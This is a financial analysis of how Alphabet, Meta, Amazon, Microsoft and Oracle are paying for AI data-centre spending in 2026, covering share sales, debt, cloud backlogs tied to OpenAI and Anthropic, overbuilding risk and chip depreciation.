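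For this reason, Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* treated only $50 billion of the original $80 billion as important to investors. Subtracting the same $30 billion from the final $90 billion leaves $60 billion. But the $30 billion is still new money from shareholders. Alphabet used to pay these taxes out of its own cash, which was in effect another kind of buyback. It can now spend that cash on something else, and there will be more shares outstanding as a result.

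Selling shares in June was fairly cheap for Alphabet. If it had sold all $50 billion of ordinary and preferred shares at about $350 each, it would have issued around 143 million shares, or 1.2% of the company. At the third quarter's rate, 1.2% of operating income is $1.9 billion a year. Borrowing $50 billion at an assumed 5% would cost $2.5 billion a year, and Alphabet would have to repay the loan. The new shareholders do better than lenders if profits grow, because they own 1.2% of Alphabet's future profits.

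Alphabet's Class A shares closed on October 29 at 19% below the $351.81 Berkshire paid for each. At the October 29 price, Alphabet would have to issue about 176 million shares to raise $50 billion.

### Meta's shares without votes

Meta launched its own sale on October 26, five days after it reported negative free cash flow. It sold $12.5 billion of convertible preferred shares and $25 billion of ordinary Class A shares, at $625 each. It also plans to sell up to $60 billion of new Class C shares in 2027, as BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches US$35B stock offering to fund AI expansion* (2026) reported.

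Meta has not yet received the money from its Class A share sale. It used a forward sale, in which two banks supplied investors with 40 million shares immediately and could borrow those shares from other holders. Meta has until November 19, 2027 to issue its own shares and collect about $24.9 billion. The agreement fixes the price now but delays dilution until Meta issues the shares.

Meta's Class C shares will carry no votes. After a new charter takes effect on January 19, 2027, Meta plans to give shareholders one Class C share for every share they own. This resembles a two-for-one stock split, because each shareholder's stake in the company and portion of the votes stay the same. Any Class C shares Meta sells afterwards will dilute existing owners' claim on profits but not their votes.

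*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) describes how a special committee of Meta's board arrived at the plan over eight months and 33 meetings. In May, management had presented forecasts in which Meta needed to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as that autumn. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls about 60.6% of the votes, told the committee that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power.

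The new share class protects Zuckerberg's voting majority, which was in little danger. Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling voting shares before he lost it, according to Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*. His share of the votes would fall from 60.6% to 50% if the total number of votes grew by 21%. At that rate, the $25 billion Class A sale adds less than 1% to the total and lowers his share by about half a percentage point. Selling the full $97.5 billion plan as voting shares would still have left him with more than 58%.

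The plan also helps Zuckerberg personally. He may immediately sell 20% of the Class C shares he receives (Almazora, 2026, *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*). That is a tenth of his economic stake, and he could use the money to pay a proposed California tax on billionaires without giving up any votes. In return, he agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, complaining that he "has always been fixated with his control" (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

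The committee wanted to act quickly "to secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", and named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies drawing on the same investors. It also acknowledged that Meta had enough money for its current needs.

### How much strain there is

Investors still want these companies' bonds. Alphabet's $25 billion sale in August drew about $115 billion of orders, though Alphabet had to offer higher yields than before. Order totals exaggerate demand somewhat, because investors can withdraw their orders when the bank lowers the yield. The following week, investors in the US market withdrew an unusually large share of their initial orders, 金融界 reported.

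The spread on US investment-grade bonds averaged about 70 basis points in late November. That was low by the standards of the past few decades, although 中财网 called it high, and far below the 240 to 335 basis points that Oracle paid that month. Total borrowing costs were a bigger problem, because government bonds paid much more than they had for most of the past decade. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, warned that technology companies were competing with governments for capital, according to Free Press Journal's *US Tech Giants’ AI Boom Drives $223 Billion Bond Surge*.

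The large cloud companies' debt also looks manageable next to their earnings. It grew by $365 billion between the end of 2024 and late November 2026, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation grew by $323 billion, so they added $1.13 of debt for each extra dollar of these earnings. But this measure leaves out depreciation, which is a large expense for companies that buy a lot of servers, so it makes their debt look more manageable than it is.

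中财网 also published a forecast that the companies' free cash flow would bottom out at minus $200 billion in 2027. If that is right, they will need to borrow about as much as they did in 2026, or sell many more shares, to cover their capex.

On October 30, S&P changed the outlook on Meta's credit rating from stable to negative, citing rising capex and uncertain free cash flow. The rating itself did not change, but a negative outlook means a cut could follow. A portfolio manager at the investment firm PGIM told 王 that agencies would not readily downgrade the leading companies as long as their cloud revenue came in as expected. That reassurance applies less to Meta, which has no cloud business.

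There is little sign that any of the four will struggle to repay its debts soon. Wood sees the danger in the delay between spending and revenue, when interest builds up and profits come under pressure. Morgan Stanley analysts think that pension funds and similar investors can absorb the bonds for now, but that spreads could widen across the sector if heavy borrowing continues for two or three more years.

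### Commitments of $2.4 trillion

The companies' signed contracts will affect their borrowing for much longer than the 2026 shortfall will. In late July, Bloomberg counted almost $2.4 trillion of purchase commitments, leases and other obligations at the four companies, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. That equals about three and a half years of their combined operating cash flow. Alphabet had about $900 billion, Meta about $700 billion, and Amazon and Microsoft together had the remaining $800 billion or so.

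The total has grown since. Meta's commitments reached about $825 billion by the end of September, and Alphabet's reached about $1.08 trillion. If the counts are comparable, the two companies together added around $300 billion in three months.

These sums are not the same as debt. About half of Meta's July total was for data centre leases of up to 30 years. If the whole $350 billion fell due evenly over 30 years, it would be worth about $180 billion today at a 5% interest rate. Many of the purchase contracts, including Alphabet's, also overlap with planned capex.

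Other institutions report larger totals because they count more types of obligation. The Bank of England puts hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting both debt and commitments. The Federal Reserve counts more than $1 trillion of leases that have not begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts. Most of these figures are undiscounted, so they overstate today's burden, as the figure for Meta's leases does.

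Purchase commitments limit a company's choices more than its bonds do. Interest on $100 billion of debt might be $5 billion a year, but a company that contracts to buy $100 billion of chips must pay the full amount within a few years.

### Does outside money discipline managers?

The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that spare cash tempts managers to invest badly. Running a larger company brings them more power and usually more pay, so they would rather expand than return money to shareholders. A company that already has the cash doesn't need anyone outside it to approve the next project.

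His main example was the oil industry. Oil companies earned enormous sums after prices rose in the 1970s. They kept exploring for oil even when the expected returns were below the cost of capital, and they bought retailers and office equipment makers that they had no particular talent for running.

Jensen's remedy was heavy debt, which forces managers to pay out cash they might otherwise waste. A manager can promise a bigger dividend and cancel it later, but a company that misses an interest payment can end up in bankruptcy court. He thought debt mattered less for fast-growing companies with excellent projects and no spare cash, because they have to keep going back to investors, who can examine their plans each time.

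Jensen used the term free cash flow more narrowly than companies do, to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. A company that spends all its cash on bad projects reports free cash flow of zero, but in Jensen's sense it had plenty and wasted it. The negative figures of 2026 therefore can't show whether the hyperscalers are wasting cash in this sense, because that depends on how good the data centres are as investments.

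Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have become somewhat more like a fast-growing company that has to ask investors for money. Phillips said the AI boom now depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets". Sceptical investors, who previously could only sell their shares, can now also decline to buy new ones. A committee at Meta was clearly worried that they might.

There is little evidence so far that pressure from investors and lenders has restrained spending. Shares in Alphabet and Meta fell sharply after their October results, but neither company cut its spending plan. Oracle, whose credit is much weaker, promised investors it would limit new fundraising, which suggests that the pressure works once lenders are nervous enough.

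Meta's debt is too small to restrain its spending in the way Jensen wanted. At a 5% interest rate, the $80.9 billion of long-term debt it had at the end of September would require about $4 billion in interest a year, or 3% of its operating cash flow. Meta would have to owe about $670 billion for interest to take a quarter of that cash flow. Its strong credit also gives lenders little reason to study the data centres, because they expect advertising to repay them whether or not the data centres earn a return.

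Shareholders have a reason to watch how managers spend the money, because they lose money if the projects fail. But buyers of Class C shares will have no vote, and Meta will owe them no fixed payment. Selling these shares therefore puts less pressure on managers after the sale than any other way of raising money. Raising the money before Meta needs it reduces that pressure further, because it rebuilds the spare cash that worried Jensen. Some potential buyers are also not neutral. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell chips to Meta, expressed interest in up to $5 billion of the Class A shares, a fifth of that sale.

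Founder control has a fair defence. Jensen was mainly worried about managers who owned little of the companies they ran, whereas a founder with a large stake loses his own money when he makes mistakes. Control also lets him ignore investors who would cancel a good project because its first few years look bad, as they might have done with AWS. This defence is weaker at Meta than it was, because the new shares let Zuckerberg sell part of his stake and keep all of his votes. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder, so their shareholders could replace the board if they lost patience. Meta's investors can make it more expensive for the company to raise money, but they can't force Zuckerberg to spend less.

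## Whether the spending will pay for itself

The companies can raise the money, but their investors will do well only if the data centres earn more than they cost. In May, the Financial Times reported that analysts expected free cash flow to improve in 2027 as the spending brought in more revenue. Justin Post, an internet analyst at Bank of America, told the newspaper that the companies saw AI as a "once in a lifetime opportunity". He thought their strong balance sheets made a short period of borrowing less risky.

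### Demand above supply

Customers want more computing power than the cloud companies can supply. *Hyperscalers Stack* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) reports that AWS said it was sold out into 2028, and *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes all three big clouds as short of capacity. In a shortage, a provider can rent out new equipment quickly without cutting prices. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had combined revenue of about $110 billion in the third quarter, roughly $39 billion more than a year earlier.

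Use is growing even faster than revenue. Amazon's Bedrock service sells access to AI models and charges largely by the token, a fragment of text that a model takes in or produces. 王 reported that spending by Bedrock's Fortune 500 customers had grown nearly sevenfold in a year, and the number of tokens the service processed about 17-fold. If those customers are typical, revenue per token fell by around 60%. Amazon's cost per token has probably fallen too, but rising token counts overstate the growth in income.

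The companies also have signed contracts. The backlogs of Microsoft, Oracle, AWS and Alphabet totaled $2.49 trillion in the latest quarter, up from $2.33 trillion in August. That month, *Hyperscaler Backlog Soars to $2.33 Trillion* (Evans, 2026) argued that talk of a bubble ignored the companies' broad range of customers.

A backlog is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a cloud company lacks the capacity to deliver a service or the customer doesn't need it yet (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

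### Two customers in the backlog

OpenAI and Anthropic account for a large part of these contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts signed contracts for AI computing at face value. It attributes $730.4 billion to OpenAI, $671.5 billion to Anthropic, and $70.9 billion to Microsoft, the third-largest buyer.

AIStockWire is a small stock-news site, but its totals for the big clouds fit the amounts the companies have disclosed. The table compares these totals with each supplier's backlog. The figures for Anthropic are the minimum payments listed in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

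| $ billion | Backlog | OpenAI's contracts | Anthropic's minimums | Share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 | 250 | 44.9 | 44% |
| Oracle | 664 | 300 | None listed | 45% |
| AWS | 578 | 138 | 110.0 | 43% |
| Alphabet | 568 | None listed | 121.3 | 21% |
| **Together** | **2,487** | **688** | **276.2** | **39%** |

These shares are approximate. The cloud companies have already delivered some of what OpenAI and Anthropic ordered, so the face values overstate what is left. But Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing from Google between 2028 and 2031, which would raise the combined share to about 44%. The Information, a technology news site, put the combined share at roughly half when the total was $2 trillion, according to telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*. Between 40% and 50% seems a fair estimate.

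OpenAI and Anthropic have also driven much of the recent growth in cloud backlogs. OpenAI added $100 billion to its AWS commitment in the first quarter, which was over 80% of the increase in AWS's backlog, according to Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*.

Current cloud revenue depends less on the two AI developers. MZ (2026), who spent nine years at Microsoft signing large Azure contracts, doubted that two AI developers could suddenly be driving growth in such a big business. Anthropic's accounts allow a partial check. It spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Even if all of that went to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and even if Anthropic had bought nothing from them a year earlier, its spending would explain only about a quarter of their $39 billion increase in revenue.

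OpenAI publishes no equivalent figure, but Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Epoch AI expects the leading developers' share to grow a lot within a few years, which fits their large share of the backlog.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic would pay

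If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays them the difference. It can end the contracts if a supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach, and it can drop capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver on time.

Anthropic can afford the first year of its commitments. It has to pay $69.8 billion on all of them in the twelve months after September, according to Sean, and it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion annualized.

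Computing costs were 58% of that revenue. To keep that ratio, Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue over those twelve months, which means growing 24% a quarter. This is quite achievable, since its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. But its computing costs grew 77% in the same quarter, and they will keep rising under contracts it has already signed.

Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments in later years depends much more on revenue growth. AIStockWire puts its total commitments at about $900.9 billion, including leases that have not started, some of which can end early. If Anthropic paid this evenly over ten years, it would need revenue of about $155 billion a year, more than twice its current rate, to keep computing costs at 58% of revenue.

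Anthropic has committed to spending billions on compute, but its customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The company lost $42 billion in 2025, though $34 billion of that was an accounting charge (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*).

OpenAI's position looks weaker, though less is public. At the end of September its revenue was running at close to $50 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion because they added an estimate of sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic counts in its revenue and OpenAI does not. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year from 2027, so OpenAI has to increase its revenue very quickly, raise money from investors, or renegotiate.

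The public documents don't make clear whether OpenAI could cancel its $688 billion of contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. This may matter less than it seems, because even if OpenAI can't cancel, the three companies can collect only what it is able to pay.

Some of the money Amazon invests in Anthropic also comes back to it, because Anthropic buys computing from AWS. Amazon's free cash flow leaves out the investment but includes Anthropic's payments, so the arrangement makes free cash flow look better. The effect is limited, because even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's roughly $18 billion at AWS, that would cover only 16% of the minimum it owes there.

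A more serious problem is that the risks are linked. If businesses lose interest in AI, OpenAI and Anthropic will struggle to pay the cloud providers at the same time as the providers' other AI customers cut back, so the backlog gives the least protection when demand for AI falls.

### Overbuilding and the prisoner's dilemma

Christian Leuz, the accounting professor who doubted the companies' free cash flow figures, compares the AI build-out to investment cycles in telecommunications and chemicals. He told the Financial Times that overinvestment in such industries eventually leads to overcapacity, lower margins and weak returns.

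The cycle starts with a real shortage. Prices are high, so every producer orders a new plant. The plants take years to build and open at about the same time, and together they can produce more than customers want. Prices then fall a long way, because the owners have already paid for the plants and will run them as long as sales cover the running costs.

The same could happen with computing. Suppose $100 of equipment brings in $40 a year and $10 of that pays for power and staff, leaving the $30 assumed for Amazon's equipment. In a glut, the owner is still better off renting it out for $11 a year than switching it off. The price can therefore fall by almost three quarters before any capacity leaves the market.

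A company that foresees this may build anyway. "They have to invest when their competition invests," Leuz said, calling it "essentially a prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each cell in the illustration below shows yearly profits after equipment costs, in billions of dollars, with our firm's first and its rival's second.

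| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Our firm holds back** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **Our firm builds** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

If the rival holds back, our firm earns $70 billion by building and $50 billion by holding back. If the rival builds, our firm earns $30 billion by building and $10 billion by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way. Both therefore build and earn $30 billion each, although each would have earned $50 billion if both had held back. They can't agree to build less, because competition law generally forbids such deals.

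The dilemma arises only if firms earn less when they all build than when they all hold back. That is likely if they are mostly competing for the same customers. If new capacity lets customers do things they couldn't do before, both firms might earn $60 billion by building. Each would still want to build, but neither would regret that the other did too.

Leuz's claim also holds only if the firm that waits does badly. If it could earn $40 billion while its rival built, perhaps by renting cheap capacity later, it would prefer that to the $30 billion from building too. The Financial Times reported that technology executives feel compelled to keep up because they fear being left behind, but they could be overestimating that danger.

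So far the evidence is against the first assumption, since all three clouds are building fast, selling all their capacity and earning more. But the 2026 shortage reflects orders from earlier years. Much of the equipment now on order will arrive in 2027 and 2028, when the market could look quite different. In March, Mittal of the bond manager Pimco told Fortune (2026) that overinvestment over the next two years might lead to a correction or a slowdown in growth.

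### The telecoms boom of 1996 to 2002

The US telecoms boom is the best-known recent example of such a cycle. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the industry to more competition, and companies raced to lay fibre-optic cable. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. New equipment also greatly increased how much data each fibre could carry. Prices collapsed and dozens of companies failed, including WorldCom, whose bankruptcy in July 2002 was then the largest in US history.

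| | US telecoms, 1996 to 2002 | Hyperscalers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | Over $500 billion in about five years, or roughly 1% of US GDP a year | About $725 billion in one year, or over 2% of US GDP if the companies spent it all there |
| Debt | Paid for most of the investment | New debt equal to 32% of capex |
| Unused capacity | Most of the new fibre; some estimates put the share in use below 5% | Little so far |
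| Life of the main asset | Decades | Perhaps three to six years for servers |

The AI boom is therefore larger, even relative to the economy, but depends less on debt. J.P. Morgan Asset Management also notes that cash flow pays for most of the AI build-out, unlike earlier infrastructure booms. But the gap in reliance on debt is narrowing. New debt at the four companies and Oracle was 32% of capex over the year to mid-2026 (FactSet, 2026), up from 9% in their 2024 financial years.

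Many of the failed telecoms companies were new and had no other business to fall back on, whereas Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could write off a year's worth of data centres and survive. The comparison with the telecoms companies fits Oracle better, and it fits the neoclouds best, which are smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to rent out AI chips.

By the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were each putting at least 40% of their revenue into capital spending, so an older argument that the hyperscalers could comfortably afford their spending no longer holds. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* made that argument when the spending had reached just over 16% of revenue, and telecoms operators typically spent 16% to 18%.

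Unused fibre stayed useful, and internet companies later bought or rented much of it cheaply. An idle AI chip loses most of its value within a few years, so an owner that overbuilds can't wait for demand to catch up. But a glut of chips would end sooner than a glut of fibre, because capacity shrinks once companies stop replacing old servers.

### How long AI chips stay useful

The companies mostly assume servers last five or six years. Sceptics think AI chips lose their value sooner, and Evalueserve (2026), a consultancy, suggests three to five years. The table applies three possible lifespans to $100 billion of servers that bring in $30 billion a year after running costs.

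| Useful life | Depreciation a year, $ billion | Total cash received, $ billion | Yearly rate of return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 16.7 | 180 | About 20% |
| Four years | 25.0 | 120 | About 8% |
| Three years | 33.3 | 90 | About −5% |

The last two columns show that the same servers are an excellent investment if they earn for six years but lose money if they earn for only three. A shorter life is often treated as an accounting question because going from six years to three doubles yearly depreciation, but the effect on returns matters more.

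Analysts' forecasts imply returns of a similar size. They expected the four companies and Oracle to generate $340 billion more operating cash flow in 2027 than in 2025, according to Murugaboopathy and Dogra. The companies' capex for 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.2 trillion, based on Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. That is about $28.50 of extra cash a year for each $100 spent. The annual return is about 18% if the equipment lasts six years, but under 6% if it lasts four. Allowing for buildings, which last much longer than servers, would raise these estimates, while excluding the extra cash that will come from older businesses would lower them.

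AI chips rarely wear out in three years, but owners retire them when a newer chip would earn more in the same space with the same electricity. If a new chip does three times as much work per watt, a data centre short of power gives up a lot of revenue by keeping the old ones. If new chips are scarce and power is available, the old ones stay in use. The economic life of a chip therefore depends on whether power or new chips are in shorter supply, which could change from year to year.

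Chip rental prices are the best public evidence of whether the spending will pay for itself. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, fell from roughly $8 an hour early in the boom to between $2 and $3 by 2025. But prices rose 20% when Oracle's older chip contracts came up for renewal in 2026.

Most of those chips were four or more years old, which is evidence against a three-year life, at least during a shortage, but doesn't establish a six-year one. The huge batches bought in 2025 and 2026 will be four years old in 2029 and 2030, when they will have to compete with all the chips the companies have bought since.

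The companies disagree about how long servers stay useful. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing so quickly, while Meta raised its estimate to five and a half.

### Forecasts for 2027 to 2029

Analysts have pushed back when they expect free cash flow to recover. In May 2026, they expected an improvement in 2027. S&P Global then predicted a recovery starting in 2027 or 2028, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. By late August, S&P Global Ratings expected no recovery until 2029, according to its report *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026).

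The forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different companies. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports one by Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research, a London equity research firm. The latest comes from 中财网, which doesn't name the forecaster.

| Published | Forecaster | Companies | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | S&P Global Ratings | The four, Oracle and SpaceX | Negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, recovery in 2029 | Revenue speeds up and capex growth slows in 2028 |
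| September 2026 | Arete Research | The four | Capex of $1.8 trillion through 2028, $600 billion more than their underlying businesses generate | Not stated |
| November 2026 | Not named | Large cloud companies | A low of minus $200 billion in 2027, then a recovery | Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation grow 30% a year to 2029 |

S&P Global Ratings expected all six companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026. It is probably wrong about Microsoft, which generated $54 billion of free cash flow in the first nine months, or $36 billion if new finance leases count as purchases. S&P may use a stricter measure, but it would have to be much stricter to produce a negative figure.

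Arete's figures can't span all of 2026 to 2028. The four companies planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, which would leave less than $550 billion for each of the next two years. The forecast makes more sense for 2027 and 2028 only, with $900 billion of capex and $600 billion of cash coming in each year. The four generated about $677 billion in the twelve months to September, so Fontanelli may be leaving out the income from AI. In that case, AI revenue and outside investors would together have to cover the two-year gap of $600 billion.

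A rough projection gives results close to the published forecasts. The four companies and Oracle had operating cash flow of about $724 billion in their latest twelve months. The projection uses this as the 2026 figure and assumes it grows 23% a year, the trend Epoch AI measured. It also assumes that capex follows the consensus published by Vanguard, which seems to cover the same five companies.

| $ billion | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
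|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 891 | 1,095 | 1,347 |
| Capex | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−209** | **−105** | **+247** |
| Free cash flow if operating cash flow grows 15% a year | −267 | −243 | +1 |
| Free cash flow if capex grows 23% a year after 2027 | −209 | −258 | −317 |

Free cash flow reaches its low in 2027 and recovers by 2029, even if operating cash flow grows no faster than it does now. If that growth slows to 15%, the recovery comes only slightly later. But if capex keeps growing as fast as operating cash flow, free cash flow does not recover. The forecasts of a recovery therefore depend mainly on capex levelling off at a little over $1 trillion a year.

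Analysts have a poor record of forecasting this spending. In December 2025, Bank of America expected the hyperscalers' capex to reach $632 billion in 2029, according to Fortune (2025). Within a few months, the four companies were planning to spend more than that in 2026. The consensus for 2027 has also risen, from about $950 billion in July to about $1.1 trillion in Vanguard's figures.

The spending may still pay off. The companies raised their plans partly because customer demand grew, and if it keeps growing, operating cash flow may beat the forecasts too. Analysts expect the five companies to spend $5.3 trillion through 2030, and Liam Hynes and Drew Bowers of S&P Global told CFO Dive that the main risk was a shift to debt "before returns validate the spending".

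### The November fall in AI shares

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The Nasdaq closed about 12% below its October 6 record.

Most commentators blamed the US midterm elections two days earlier. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to limit data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology, thought at least 10% of the planned AI data centres would never go ahead. He now expected capex growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029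 (Oreskovic, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026).

Others pointed to the cost of borrowing. US interest rates had risen late in the summer, which made borrowing harder for the neoclouds, and the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record. Investors also had doubts about returns. Ted Parkhill of Incline Investment Management told Reuters that investors were shifting their focus from AI's promise to its price.

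The pattern of losses fits the first two explanations better than the third. Nvidia fell 9% that day, the chipmaker AMD 15% and CoreWeave 12%, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell only 2% to 3.4%. If investors had decided that data centres would never earn back their cost, the shares of the companies paying for them should have fallen more. The biggest losers were companies that sell chips or need constant access to loans, which would suffer most if construction slowed. But chip shares usually move more than the market, so this isn't conclusive.

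Limits on construction would both help and hurt the hyperscalers. Lower capex would raise free cash flow within a year or two, and scarce capacity would keep prices high, so a legal limit could even free them from the prisoner's dilemma that Leuz describes. But they would have less capacity to sell later, and a half-finished site that loses its permit earns nothing. They may also build elsewhere. Oreskovic reported that Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said the day after the vote that every hyperscaler was considering whether to build outside the United States.
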